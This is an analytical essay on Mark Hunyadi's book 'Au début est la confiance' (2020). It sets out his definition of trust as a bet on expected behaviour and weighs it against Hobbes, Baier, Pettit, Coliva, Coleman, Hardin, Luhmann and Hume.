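# Mark Hunyadi's "Au début est la confiance" (2020): trust as a bet on expected behaviour

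## The book and its definition of trust

*Au début est la confiance* ("In the beginning is trust"; writer's translation, here and throughout), by Mark Hunyadi (2020), is a work of social philosophy in French. Hunyadi argues that people act only by counting on things, other people and institutions to behave in certain ways. Someone who crosses a street, for example, counts on the ground to hold and the drivers to stop. He defines trust as the bet people make when they act on such expectations.

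Hunyadi teaches social, moral and political philosophy at UCLouvain, the French-speaking university of Louvain in Belgium. He was born in Geneva in 1960 to parents who had fled Hungary four years earlier, and did early research with the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, according to *Le Covid nous invite à remettre la confiance au centre* (2021), an interview in the French daily La Croix. He works in the tradition of the Frankfurt School, a line of social theorists who combined philosophy with criticism of society.

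The book came out in November 2020, according to Pascal Martin's interview with Hunyadi in the Belgian daily *Le Soir* the following March. It has 288 pages and belongs to "La pensée élargie", a series that the philosopher Jean-Marc Ferry directs for the publisher Le Bord de l'eau. Hunyadi began it years before the pandemic but finished it in May 2020, and he added a foreword on the Covid lockdowns. He observes there that, for the first time in generations, a rule bound everybody, and it required them to isolate. People shut in with their screens were living as the isolated individual whom economists had long taken as their model.

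The first of the book's two parts sets out a theory of trust. In the second, Hunyadi applies that theory to society and asks what erodes trust; he mainly suspects digital technology. He puts the theory first because he thinks people talk of a "crisis of trust" or a "society of distrust" without a clear idea of what trust is. Philosophers have done little to clarify it. By his count, Heidegger never uses the word in *Being and Time*, and Rawls and Habermas acknowledge that trust matters but say little about it. French law punishes abuse of trust, but no statute defines trust.

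### The pilot in the cockpit

Hunyadi told La Croix that this neglect arose because Western philosophy since the fourteenth century has developed the means to describe the individual will, and having to trust somebody looks like a threat to a will that wants its own way. He compares such an individual to a pilot in a cockpit, sealed off from the world and steering by the data on his screens. The pilot has his own aims and approaches other people when he sees some advantage in it, so contract becomes the natural form of every relationship. Hunyadi grants that this picture is effective and that modern societies have achieved a great deal with it, but he thinks it is false, or at best partial, since "even the pilot in his cockpit needs trust".

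He traces the picture to nominalism, the medieval doctrine that only individual things are real and that general terms such as "man" or "society" are names in the mind. He illustrates it with a passage from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher whom he considers the greatest political nominalist. In it, a client who asks a painter for a portrait of "a man" leaves the choice of sitter to the painter, who must still choose a particular man because there is no man in general to paint.

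The 2020 book moves from this point about words to the cockpit in a few pages. Hunyadi's shorter, later book, *Faire confiance à la confiance* (2023), gives a fuller account. It describes two objections that the nominalists raised against the world of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, in which everything has a nature and tends towards its proper end. The logical objection was that nobody has ever met Man, only individuals such as Pierre or Jeanne. The theological objection was that if things had essences, God would have had to respect them in creating the world, but an all-powerful God does not have to respect anything. William of Ockham, and before him John Duns Scotus (not a nominalist himself, but a decisive influence), therefore held that God created by will alone. God could have made hatred of one's neighbour a merit, because what is good is good only because he willed it. On Hunyadi's account,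 modern thinkers eventually came to conceive the human will in the same way, as a power that sets its own ends.

This change created a problem that Aristotle did not have. For Aristotle, people form societies by nature, as spiders spin webs, so the bond between them needs no special explanation. Once each person is a separate will with private ends, we have to explain how a social order can arise from many wills with different aims. Hunyadi calls this the nominalist problem.

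This history depends mostly on the theological objection. Someone can believe that only individuals exist and also that they are attached to one another from birth, so the logical thesis alone does not lead to the cockpit picture of the self. Hunyadi relies on historians such as Hans Blumenberg and André de Muralt for the claim that the medieval doctrine of God's will shaped the modern idea of the self. He also stretches the word "nominalist" a good deal, and by 2023 he is reading Margaret Thatcher's remark that there is no such thing as society as a nominalist manifesto. None of this damages his account of trust, which does not depend on the genealogy, because the cockpit picture would be open to the same criticism even if it had first appeared in 1800.

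### Hobbes and the bond of pacts

Before defining trust, Hunyadi argues that no theory of society can do without it. He makes the case using the philosophy that seems least likely to support it, that of Hobbes. Hobbes wanted to explain social order without assuming morality or a natural liking for company. He started from Galileo's idea that a moving body keeps moving until something stops it, and he thought of desire in the same way, as a movement from one object to the next with no final goal. Hunyadi compares the result to an endless billiard table on which the balls change course only when they collide.

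He then reconstructs how order arises from this, in three stages that rely only on self-interest. First, people desire objects. Second, once they have enjoyed them, they want to secure that enjoyment for the future. Third, they desire to go on living, which ranks above the other two desires because all desire depends on it. This third desire leads them to calculate that they had better submit to a common power strong enough to restrain everyone, which Hobbes calls the Leviathan.

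In Hobbes's account, people should seek peace to preserve themselves, and the first rule that follows is that they should keep their covenants. He says a contract can be completed at once, as when two people swap goods, whereas a covenant includes a promise to perform later, as when one person lends another money. The lender has to believe that the borrower means to repay, and Hobbes himself wrote in *De Cive* (1642) that "Faith only is the Bond of Contracts". Hunyadi sees this as a major concession, because billiard balls can neither make promises nor believe them. A promise concerns something that is not yet the case, so making one requires language, and pushes and collisions cannot produce it. If the pact needs trust, and the forces Hobbes began with cannot yield trust, then he has brought it in from outside. Hunyadi concludes that trust was there all along, as an elementary force of connection,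 and that a theory of society ought to start from it.

His textual point has support from Baumgold (2013), who in *"Trust" in Hobbes's Political Thought* finds it odd that readers seldom think of trust as one of Hobbes's concepts, given that it is central to Hobbes's definition of a covenant.

Hobbes's answer, though, is fear. He writes in *The Leviathan* that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Where a sovereign punishes those who break their word, each person can count on the others because the others fear punishment. Trust would then be a product of the forces after all. Anderson reads him this way in *Hobbes, Locke, and Hume on Trust and the Education of the Passions*. In the state of nature, where people have no common power over them, extending trust is "always a sucker's game", and any covenant that rests on mutual trust is void. Words are too weak to hold back ambition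 and greed, so the covenant needs the help of a passion, and Hobbes recommends fear.

Hunyadi replies that people make alliances before there is any sovereign to fear. Hobbes says that the weakest man can kill the strongest "by confederacy with others that are in the same danger", which people could not do if they were pure forces. Hobbes also says that covenants in the state of nature are void, not that they never happen. Hunyadi takes "void" to mean unreasonable from the standpoint of self-preservation, so people do make these covenants but are foolish to do so. The French philosopher Alain Boyer had seen a contradiction between these small alliances and Hobbes's official doctrine of a war of all against all. For Hunyadi, the contradiction disappears if trust is an original disposition that becomes effective only under a strong state.

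The alliances are weaker evidence than he suggests. Fear of a common enemy may be all that brings Hobbes's confederates together, and Hobbes adds that they fall back into war among themselves once the enemy is gone. A disposition to keep faith also need not be present from the start. Anderson points to a line in *De Cive* that says man becomes fit for society "not by nature, but by education", and to the duty Hobbes gives the sovereign to teach his subjects what to feel.

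The founding of the state is more difficult for Hobbes to explain, because fear of the sovereign cannot hold together the covenant that creates the sovereign. People who set up a state by agreement submit, in Hobbes's words, "voluntarily, on confidence to be protected by him against all others", and they must have this confidence before the protection exists. Anderson finds the missing fear in religion, where the parties swear an oath and dread the "Powers invisible" that would punish a breach. But then each party has to count on the others to dread those powers too. Fear can give people a reason to expect others to keep their word, but they still have to form that expectation, and to that extent Hunyadi's lesson holds. Hobbes's account is not enough to support Hunyadi's stronger claim that trust is a force in its own right which self-interest could never generate.

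### From the balcony to the road

Hunyadi uses an example from road traffic to define trust. A woman watching a street from her balcony notices that drivers generally stop at red lights, pedestrians use the pavement and cyclists keep to the right. She could record these regularities as a zoologist records the habits of animals. Nothing she does depends on them, because she is not taking part in the traffic.

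Then she goes down, gets on her bicycle and joins the traffic. Now she has to count on the same regularities. If she waited to see what each driver did, she would put off moving indefinitely, so she has to presuppose what the others will do and move on that basis. Hunyadi says she now has an expectation of behaviour (*attente de comportement*), and that people act in trust when they make their own conduct depend on the conduct they expect of others.

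Hunyadi gives the example of two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road. Either could swerve and kill them both, yet each keeps going. "The proof of my trust", Hunyadi writes, is that I pass him. A driver who really did not trust the other would stop, and one who distrusted everybody on the road would never set off. Each driver acts on what he expects the other to do, or as Hunyadi puts it, "the supposed future of his action is the present of mine".

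The French word *attente*, used here for expectation, can mislead because it also means waiting. Hunyadi's example of waiting is Giovanni Drogo, the officer in Dino Buzzati's novel *The Tartar Steppe*, who spends his life watching for an attack from the north. Drogo's waiting fills the time before an event, whereas the cyclist's expectation takes no time and is part of the way she rides.

A sceptic could say that the woman believes the same things about drivers on her bicycle as she did on her balcony, and only has more to lose. Hunyadi can accept that the content of the belief is the same, because the difference he means is in its role. On the balcony she can revise a wrong guess at leisure, while on the road she has already acted on it. The traffic example does not settle the separate question of whether she formed the expectation by working out the odds.

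Hunyadi defines trust as a bet on expected behaviour (*un pari sur les comportements attendus*). He reaches this definition through some riskier cases: lending money to someone who may not repay it, hiring a babysitter who could harm the child, marrying a person who might be unfaithful, and buying a used car from a dealer who might be a crook. In each case, the person acts on expected conduct even though things can go wrong, which Hunyadi says is the structure of a bet.

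The word "bet" fits trust in several ways. Betting is something one does, and a person who declines to act has declined to bet. A bet also concerns the future, and the person betting can win or lose something. With trust, the prize is unusual because it is being able to carry out the action at all. A cyclist who trusts the traffic, for example, wins her ride across town. Hunyadi admits that this sounds modest, but he thinks the smooth running of daily life consists entirely of such winnings.

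Hunyadi holds that people who cross a road are placing a bet. The bet is usually tacit, he says, "a logical structure, not an empirical event", so it is no objection to him that drivers report having no bet in mind. But this means he cannot appeal to what people notice in themselves either, and has to show from the structure of the action that a bet is there. He also has to show this for many actions besides crossing a road. The Chair Values and Policies of Personal Information's *Conference Au début est la confiance* (2021), a summary of an event at which he presented the book, lists an alarm clock, a baker and money among the things on which people bet. He also revives an old word, *fiance*, for the trust that people place in a floor or a door handle without being aware of it.

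The definition also distinguishes adapting from coordinating, which look alike from outside. If the oncoming car does swerve, the driver brakes or turns the wheel. Hunyadi calls this adapting, which is a reaction to something that has happened. Coordinating means acting on a presupposition about what will happen. Trust is a form of coordinating, since nobody can trust another person after the fact. In real traffic the two are hard to separate, because a driver who brakes for one car is also counting on his brakes and on the driver behind. Hunyadi's view of disappointment is compatible with this. He says that a friend's betrayal brings down a world but not the world, since every disappointment is local and takes place within a wider trust that survives it.

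### Having trust and giving it

People also speak of trust as a feeling rather than an act, and Hunyadi uses two French expressions to distinguish the two. *Avoir confiance*, to have trust, describes a sense of assurance, more or less the opposite of fear, that someone or something will behave as expected. It includes a judgement that the other is reliable. *Faire confiance*, literally "to make trust" but better translated as "to give trust", describes the act. A man can have complete trust in a mechanic without ever taking his car to him, but to give the mechanic his trust he has to hand over the car.

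The feeling of trust, where there is one, comes before the act and helps to bring it about. Hunyadi calls this feeling a stepping stone. He also places psychology here, since upbringing, past disappointments, intuition and even calculation all affect how ready a person is to bet, though none of them is the bet. Self-confidence is a limiting case, the feeling that one will live up to one's own expectations. The trust people have can therefore rise and fall, but the trust they give cannot, because they either act or do not. A government that promises to "increase trust" is trying to strengthen the feeling, in the hope that citizens will then vote.

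If the feeling is only one motive among others, someone can give trust without having much of the feeling. Hunyadi mentions a patient in a medical emergency whose life is in the hands of a doctor she knows nothing about. By his definition she trusts the doctor, or at least the medical system, however she feels about it. Many readers will find this odd and would say that she had no choice. The definition doesn't distinguish a willing bet from a reluctant one, so any difference between them must lie in the feeling. Tying trust so closely to action has this drawback, but it lets Hunyadi apply the concept to what people do even when they feel nothing in particular, as on most car journeys.

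Hunyadi explicitly places the definition within the theory of action. It describes how action works and leaves open whether anyone ought to trust or deserves to be trusted. He once calls expectations of behaviour "normative" but immediately corrects this to "practical", meaning that they guide what the agent does. A driver who drifts out of his lane disappoints an expectation, but Hunyadi does not consider this primarily a moral fault. The rules involved are functional and concern the competence that a driving licence certifies. Someone who makes a promise does take on a moral obligation to keep it, but this obligation is added to the bet and does not change the bet's form.

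Hunyadi draws the same line for institutions. Political theory studies whether the expectations they create are legitimate, and the philosophy of action studies how those expectations allow people to coordinate. Kant's test of publicity, which holds that a political principle is unjust if it has to stay secret to succeed, belongs to political theory. It gives a reason not to trust certain institutions but does not explain what trusting an institution is. On Hunyadi's definition, two burglars who rely on each other during a break-in trust each other as fully as any two colleagues. Yet he says in his introduction that trust will also serve to judge social conditions "normatively", and for that he will need a further premise about why it is bad for people to have fewer occasions to bet on one another.

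## Whether relying on things and institutions is trust

Most philosophers who write about trust would say that people trust one another but only rely on floors and door handles. In *Qu'est-ce que la confiance ?* ("What is trust?"), the central chapter of his 2020 book, Hunyadi calls such theories discontinuist because they treat reliance and trust as two different relations. His own continuist theory treats them as one relation that varies by degree. He concedes that discontinuists are a large majority and have psychological, moral and linguistic reasons for their view.

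### The case for a difference

The majority view owes much to the moral philosopher Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). She imagines a local shop after somebody has poisoned food on its shelves. The customers may have nowhere else to buy food, so they keep coming and count on newly hired guards to deter another poisoning. They still rely on their fellow shoppers but no longer trust them. Baier thinks they have stopped relying on other people's goodwill, and as a first approximation she defines trust as accepting that others could show one ill will while not expecting them to. People can also rely on motives other than goodwill, as a blackmailer relies on his victim's fear without trusting him.

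Reliance and trust also fail in different ways. Baier writes that people who trust "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down.

Pettit (2004), in *Trust, Reliance and the Internet*, also uses Kant's neighbours, but he explains differently what their reliance on Kant lacks. For him, relying on someone means acting on a confident belief about how that person will behave, and relying on a doctor in this sense hardly differs from relying on a bridge. Trust adds two conditions. The other person must know that I am relying on him, and I must expect this knowledge to give him a further reason to do what I am counting on. It often will, because most people want others to think well of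 them. Trusting them shows a good opinion that they would lose by letting the truster down. Someone who trusts therefore takes a risk, but taking it openly improves his odds, whereas relying on a bridge does not make it any safer.

Pettit's argument seems to me the best one for the majority, because it rests on a difference in how trust works and not only in how people feel when it fails. The French sociologist Louis Quéré, whom Hunyadi quotes at length, adds that a person who trusts leaves something he values in another's care and gives the other nearly full discretion over it. Baier also came to think of trust as entrusting. She gives the example of a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting. However kind his intentions, he has gone beyond what the parents left to him, which a chair cannot do because it has no discretion to misuse.

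### Fiance and the collapsing chair

Hunyadi replies that his opponents confuse what people trust with how consciously they trust it. They concentrate on explicit commitments such as promises and contracts, and since only persons can make these, they conclude that trust exists only between persons. Hunyadi treats the two as separate variables. Some combinations are impossible, since nobody can sign a contract with a chair, but people can count on money or the legal system as unthinkingly as on a door handle.

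This diagnosis does not fit Baier. Her 1986 article allows for unconscious trust, and even for trust that the trusted person does not know about. In *Response to Olli Lagerspetz* (1997), she also denied having meant that trust must begin with a voluntary act. She limits trust to persons because she thinks it depends on goodwill, so the existence of much unconscious trust is not an objection to her view. It is a stronger objection to Pettit, who requires the truster to make his reliance known.

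Hunyadi calls trust without awareness *fiance*; French has no other noun corresponding to "reliance". The French Academy's dictionary of 1694 defined the word as "assurance, certain hope" and already considered it old. Hunyadi uses it for people's relation to the fiduciary frame (*cadre fiduciaire*), the background of things they take to be dependable while they attend to something else. He borrows this phrase from Quéré, who used it only for the moral norms behind personal trust. Someone going out for bread may think about which baker to choose, but not about whether the road will hold. A sprinter who tears a muscle at the eighth stride knew that muscles tear, but he had put the possibility out of his mind in order to run, so his own body had become part of the frame.

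Hunyadi insists that fiance is not a store of knowledge. A pedestrian does not add up the reasons the tar will not melt and his ankle will not give way. He learned as a child what he could do, and in learning how things behaved, he also learned how they should behave next time. After a while the expected behaviour seems to belong to the things themselves, as transparency belongs to glass. Hunyadi calls this a necessary illusion, because expectations belong to the person who has them and can turn out wrong.

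Hunyadi's evidence that people have expectations they are unaware of is that they can be surprised. When a chair collapses during a dinner conversation, or a familiar key snaps in the lock, something in the background suddenly takes up all of a person's attention. Hunyadi argues that nobody could be surprised without having expected something else. The diner was therefore counting on the chair, although he was thinking only about the conversation.

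The diner put his whole weight on the chair, and it is hard to describe that without saying that he counted on its holding, even if a sceptic might say that he simply had no thought of a collapse, which is different from expecting the chair to hold. The argument shows that he had an expectation, but not that the expectation amounts to trust. The woman watching the traffic from her balcony would be as surprised as any cyclist to see a car run a red light, and she has not bet on anything. To get from expectation to trust, Hunyadi needs his definition, by which acting on an expectation is enough, and Baier and Pettit deny that it is.

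### Persons and institutions

Hunyadi arranges what people trust on three levels: material things, persons and institutions. Fiance extends beyond material things. People queuing outside a cinema rely on expectations that they notice only when somebody pushes in. He thinks that terrorist attacks on café terraces have symbolic force because they attack the unnoticed expectations that let people have a drink together without thinking about their safety. Many expectations between persons also come with social roles. A customer expects the butcher to sell meat that has not gone off, and doesn't need to know anything about the butcher's character.

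The source of the expectation differs from one level to the next, and so do the reasons for betting. People trust the ground because, in most places, it has never moved. They may trust a supermarket's food because of the chain's reputation, its interest in keeping customers, or some vague idea of health inspections. Hunyadi grants that trust in persons has a new element, the other party's commitment, which is absent from trust in the ground. People state this commitment outright when they promise, and a driving licence lets strangers presuppose it without looking into one another's motives.

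By this point Hunyadi has conceded most of what the majority wants. He calls the difference one of degree. Commitment does vary by degree between an anonymous supermarket and a promise made to a friend, but not between the supermarket and the ground, because either someone has made a commitment or no one has. Hunyadi tries to narrow this gap with manufactured objects, which their makers often guarantee, but then the commitment is the maker's. Pettit's view that trust is one kind of reliance might have served him better, because it allows all reliance to share a structure while trusting a person still differs in kind from sitting on a chair.

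Hunyadi defines an institution as a set of publicly accepted and recognised rules that stabilise what its users expect of one another's behaviour in a particular domain. Courts, tax offices, money, marriage and language are all institutions in this sense. He does not think shared beliefs alone could hold a society together, because people with the same beliefs may act in contradictory ways. Institutions help them coordinate by fixing what they can count on. Banking involves at least three such expectations. The bank counts on its customers not to withdraw all their money at once, the customers count on sound management of the currency, and the lender counts on the borrower to repay. The first expectation is statistical and the last fairly personal, but Hunyadi describes all three as bets on expected behaviour.

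Hunyadi says that people have latent trust (*confiance latente*) in the institutions around them when they are not using them, which is most of the time. A man buying bread, for example, has latent trust in the courts, which are there if he needs them. Fiance is part of an action, as when a driver counts on his brakes, whereas latent trust concerns rules that surround the action but are not part of it. A citizen's trust in the government can change form. It is latent while he gets on with his job. It becomes fiance when he joins a demonstration or starts a company, because he is then using his rights without thinking about them. It becomes explicit when the press examines a minister's conduct, or at an election, where voting means betting on one set of expectations over another.

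Latent trust is hard to reconcile with the definition of trust as a bet that people make by acting. Hunyadi says that the bread buyer bets on the street, the bread and the payment, but not on the legal rules around them. If his purchase contains no bet on the courts, then by that definition he is not trusting them. If it does depend on them, he is trusting them in the mode of *fiance*, and the category of latent trust is unnecessary. Latent trust looks more like having trust (*avoir confiance*) than giving it.

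### The baker and the promise

In Hunyadi's account, trust becomes an ethical matter when it involves persons, though more so with some than with others. He compares a customer who counts on a baker with someone who counts on a promise, both of whom are making a bet in his sense.

The division of labour settles what bakers are expected to do before any customer walks in, whereas a promise creates a new expectation between two people who were free not to have it. Someone who fails in a role therefore falls short of a general standard, which Hunyadi calls a fault or a breach, with fraud and corruption as examples. Someone who breaks a promise betrays a particular person by disappointing an expectation he gave them. The baker has a functional obligation to do properly what the role involves, while the promiser has a moral obligation that rests on the other person's trust in his word. Hunyadi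 adds that this is why the jurist Samuel Pufendorf held that an extorted promise is void.

Hunyadi uses this comparison to answer the argument from betrayal. Betrayal occurs when one type of expectation fails, the type that depends on somebody's word, so it cannot be what defines trust in general. In a footnote he imagines being caught in the rain after a forecast of a fine afternoon. The prediction failed and nobody betrayed him, yet he says he acted in trust.

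Baier would say that he relied on the forecast, and the example doesn't show that she is wrong. The footnote also deals with only half of her sentence. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that most of the literature ignores her distinction between betraying people and merely letting them down. A baker who forgets an order has hardly betrayed his customer, but he has let her down, whereas Kant's neighbours could not say that Kant had even let them down. Hunyadi's reply therefore does not refute Baier's weaker test, which is whether someone can let us down.

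Hunyadi also seems to draw the boundary of betrayal in the wrong place. When Baier tells a friend her troubles, she trusts the friend to keep them private, though friends seldom make each other promise this. If the friend gossips, most people would call it betrayal. But Hunyadi groups friendship with the social roles, so on his scheme the friend would be guilty of a breach rather than a betrayal, like a shopkeeper who sells bad meat.

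He could avoid this result by linking betrayal to commitments of every kind, including tacit ones. The philosopher Katherine Hawley defines trust in terms of such commitments, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* recounts her example. A colleague regularly brings too much lunch to work, and you eat the leftovers. You rely on her, but you do not trust her to feed you. But suppose you both come to enjoy these meals, she tells you what she is planning for tomorrow, and you say how much you look forward to it. If she then turns up with nothing, it seems reasonable to feel betrayed. Hawley allows that roles can also confer commitments, so on her theory people can trust a baker they have never met, but they cannot trust a chair.

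### Kant's neighbour and the burglar

Suppose one of Kant's neighbours sets her clock when he passes on his afternoon walk. She trusts him by Hunyadi's definition, because she acts on the conduct she expects and will have the wrong time if he is late. A second neighbour has asked Kant to pass at half past three, and he has agreed. Both women set their clocks by him and run the same risk, but only the second has a complaint if he oversleeps. Hunyadi can explain this difference, because the second woman's expectation came from Kant's word and the first's from watching him. He keeps the distinction but stops using the word "trust" to mark it. So far the dispute is largely about vocabulary, and Pettit says he does not want to legislate how the word is used.

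A third person, a burglar, is a harder case. He has watched the house for a month and breaks in as soon as Kant sets out. He acts on conduct that he expects and does not control, and he will be worse off if Kant turns back. By the definition, he trusts Kant just as the first neighbour does.

Hunyadi could accept this, since his definition implies no approval. The wide concept also supports his claim, in the foreword to his 2023 book, that trust makes the will depend on something that does not depend on the will. This is as true of the burglar as of anybody else, so even a man who only uses other people cannot fully control his own life.

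But in his argument against Hobbes, Hunyadi also presented trust as an elementary force that connects people, and the burglar's bet doesn't connect him to Kant, who doesn't know about it and would lock his door if he did. If acting on expected behaviour is enough for trust, then every action involves trust, but its presence everywhere is not evidence of a social bond. To explain that bond, Hunyadi needs something like the commitment that he treats as an addition to trust.

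His definition works better for people who keep watching while the other person acts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who trusts another person to drive straight home from work and then secretly follows the car. Most people would say the trust has gone. Hunyadi can largely agree, because the follower is reacting to what she sees and no longer staking much on what she expects. This reasoning doesn't apply to the burglar, who did all his watching beforehand.

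### Where the debate stands

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus some further factor, but there is little consensus on what it is. Baier proposes goodwill. This looks unnecessary, because people trust strangers without assuming they have any, and insufficient, because a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting him. Pettit requires that the other person know about the reliance, which rules out much of the everyday trust that Baier had in mind.

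The philosopher Andrew Kirton gives a counterexample to the commitment account too. A sailor struggling in the sea after his ship had sunk trusted the rescue crew to ignore their duty to save the officers first, because the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats. The crew did their duty, and he felt betrayed. Some philosophers have concluded that there are several forms of trust. These difficulties lend Hunyadi's view some support, but the distinction between trust and reliance could be real even if nobody has defined it successfully.

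Others agree with Hunyadi that people can trust things. Tallant argues that people really do trust a ladder to hold their weight. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, says that a climber trusts her rope when she puts worries about its reliability out of her mind. This resembles fiance, but Nguyen presents it as a second form of trust, alongside trust in agents, and does not try to merge the two. The attitude is also not quite a bet, because a climber who worries about the rope at every move but keeps climbing has bet as much as a calm one without having the attitude Nguyen describes.

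Coliva's *Hinge trust* (2025) comes closest to Hunyadi. She starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, notes on what people must leave undoubted in order to doubt anything else. Hunyadi also credits Wittgenstein with seeing that everyday certainty is not just a very secure kind of knowledge. Coliva argues that children must trust their teachers, senses and memory before they can learn to check whether any of these is reliable. She therefore wants philosophers to treat trust as basic and stop analysing it as reliance with something added. In her view, goodwill and commitment often accompany trust between people but are not part of it.

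Coliva also mentions that Italian uses one word, *affidabile*, for both "trustworthy" and "reliable", and that trust and reliance are hard to separate sharply in several modern languages. French speakers likewise use *confiance* for both people and institutions, so Hunyadi's usage sounds less strange in French than in English. But language does not settle whether reliance is trust, since Quéré kept the English word "reliance" when writing in French to preserve the distinction.

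Coliva defines trust as an unquestioning stance. A burglar who stands across the street nervously checking his watch lacks that stance, so her account, unlike Hunyadi's, can exclude him. If Hunyadi adopted this condition, he could no longer count as trust the loan that a worried lender makes after much hesitation, and he would have to give up the claim that every action is an act of trust.

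## Whether trust is a calculation

Many economists and sociologists, and some philosophers, think people trust when they judge the odds of the expected behaviour to be good enough. Hunyadi calls these theories cognitivist because they treat trust as a form of knowledge or a calculation of risk, and he argues against them in much of the second chapter of his 2020 book.

### The lender's sum

The American sociologist James Coleman wanted to know why Americans had lost trust in their institutions and whether the loss mattered. He thought he first had to work out what it means to place trust in someone. The rule he arrived at, which he set out in 1990, compares what a person gains if the other party honours the trust with what she loses if he does not. If p is the probability that he will honour it, a rational person places trust when

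p × gain > (1 − p) × loss.

Suppose a woman can lend 100 euros and get back 120. She gains 20 euros if the borrower repays and loses 100 otherwise, so she should lend only if the probability of repayment is above 5/6. Over six such loans, five repayments would earn her 100 euros and one default would lose the same amount. If the borrower offered 50 euros in interest instead of 20, a probability above 2/3 would be enough.

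The rule explains why a man may lend his neighbour a ladder but not his savings, although the neighbour is equally honest in both cases. The possible loss is much larger with the savings. Collateral makes lending easier by reducing the loss, and the threat of a lawsuit does so by raising p. The rule even covers Hunyadi's patient in a medical emergency, who knows nothing about her doctor. She will probably die without treatment, so she has little to lose by accepting it, and a modest p is enough. Coleman's rule gives a reason for her decision, which Hunyadi's definition only classifies as a bet. The gains and losses can include guilt or regret as well as money.

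Others include calculation in the definition of trust. The sociologist Diego Gambetta, who edited an influential 1988 volume on the subject, defined trust as a particular level of subjective probability that another person will do something that affects one's own action. The economist Oliver Williamson argued that economists don't need the word, because "trust" in business means a risk that people have calculated and decided to accept, and "risk" is the clearer term.

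### Hardin's encapsulated interest

The American political philosopher Russell Hardin thought that trust required more than good odds. A driver can be almost certain that an oncoming car will keep to its lane, but only because the other driver wants to stay alive, a reason that has nothing to do with the first driver. For Hardin, A trusts B only if A believes that B has a reason to act as A hopes, and that this reason has to do with A. B's interests then include, or "encapsulate", some of A's. B may want their relationship to continue, be A's friend or lover, or care about his own reputation.

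Hardin's main example comes from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. A lieutenant-colonel secretly lends army money to the merchant Trifonov, who returns it each time with a present. When the officer is about to lose his post, Trifonov keeps the last loan and denies receiving it. He had repaid the earlier loans because he expected more, and he had no reason to be honest once he could no longer expect them.

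Hardin concluded that citizens can rarely trust a government. No citizen can know the motives of thousands of officials, most of whom have never heard of her. She can still predict what they will do from what they have done before, much as she predicts that the sun will rise. Hardin would not call such prediction trust, but he thought it was all a government needed from its citizens.

### Luhmann and the crowded future

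The German sociologist Georg Simmel had earlier described trust as a hypothesis about future conduct, halfway between knowing a person and not knowing him. He observed that modern institutions reduce how much people need to know about each other before dealing with one another.

Niklas Luhmann, who studied societies as systems, started from the larger problem that the future contains far more possibilities than anyone can prepare for, particularly because other people are free to act unexpectedly. Someone who took every possibility seriously could do nothing. A person who trusts disregards most of them and acts as though they will not happen. Luhmann therefore defined trust by its function of reducing complexity. In a 1988 article, he also distinguished trust from what he called confidence. People out for a Sunday walk are confident that no car will leave the road and hit them, since they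 do not consider any alternative. The buyer of a used car does have an alternative, so she takes a risk by choosing to buy. Luhmann reserved the word "trust" for such choices.

### Hume's rowers

Hunyadi traces the cognitivist theories back to the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*, people are naturally generous to their family and friends, and need no promises among themselves. In a large society they also have to deal with strangers who want the same goods. Remembering how well cooperation worked at home, they reason that they will satisfy their own interests better by respecting each other's possessions than by fighting over them. So they come to follow a convention, as two men in a boat come to row together without promising each other anything. Seeing others keep to the convention then "gives us a confidence of the future regularity of their conduct".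 For Hume, trust thus results from cooperation that has already succeeded.

Hunyadi replies that the rowers could never have found their rhythm if neither had expected anything of the other. He contrasts them with a fly, which reacts to a person's movements but never interacts with the person, because it expects nothing of him. If the rowers were like this, each would only react to the other's last stroke, and they would not find a shared rhythm. To adjust to each other, both must already know that there is something to expect.

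This is convincing for rowing, since a rower who waits to see his partner's stroke before beginning his own will always be late. But he needs to expect very little at the first stroke. He may be testing a rhythm that he is ready to change. Hume could accept this and still say that confidence comes later, after a hundred good strokes. Both can be right under Hunyadi's own distinction between having trust and giving it. Hume explains how the rowers come to have trust, and Hunyadi points out that they had to give some before they had much.

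### What the person trusting does

Hunyadi argues, against Luhmann, that a function is not the same as an act. A man who leaves his keys with a neighbour does it so that he can go on holiday, not to reduce social complexity. Hunyadi accepts that trust reduces complexity and that sociologists may legitimately study it that way, but they are then observing it from outside. When a door handle comes off in someone's hand, an observer may say that the person misjudged the probability. From the person's own point of view, he was simply opening the door and made no calculation that could have been wrong.

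Hunyadi is right about functions, but less fair in counting Luhmann among those who treat trust as a calculation. In a passage Hunyadi quotes, Luhmann writes that trust goes beyond the available information and replaces what is missing with an inner assurance. People who do this have stopped calculating, and Luhmann's point is that they have to stop somewhere. Their real disagreement is about risk. Luhmann thinks people need less trust where there is less risk. Hunyadi maintains the reverse, that "the less risk there is, the more trust there is", because people bet most completely on what seems safest, such as the ground under their feet. This is hard to reconcile with his later complaint that digital systems erode trust by making transactions safe.

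Hunyadi replies to the economists that calculating a risk is different from taking it. An insurer can calculate a client's risks without running any of them. If trust were only an estimate, as Gambetta's definition implies, a person could trust someone completely and still refuse to act. As Hunyadi puts it, "To trust is not to calculate risks, it is to take them." He also accuses Williamson of arguing in a circle, since Williamson can replace trust with calculated risk only because he has already defined it that way.

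The charge of circularity is fair, but the reply to Gambetta is weaker. Hunyadi allows that people can have trust without acting on it. Gambetta defines something close to that, whereas Hunyadi defines the act of giving trust. Coleman, who does not appear in the index of Hunyadi's book, avoids the objection because his rule is about when to place trust, which is an act. He could agree that the calculation is not the act and still hold that a sensible person acts in line with the calculation.

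### The untried government

One of Hunyadi's two arguments against Hardin is that people often trust without knowing much about the other person's motives, or in spite of what they know. They buy things from strangers online, hire someone who has just left prison, or give a responsibility to a child they know is unreliable. Sometimes people become reliable because someone has trusted them. Hunyadi sees something admirable in such trust because it treats the other person as more than his record. Hardin might reply that being trusted gives the child a new interest in behaving well. But a parent can hand over the responsibility while far from sure that it will have this effect, and Hardin's definition excludes such cases.

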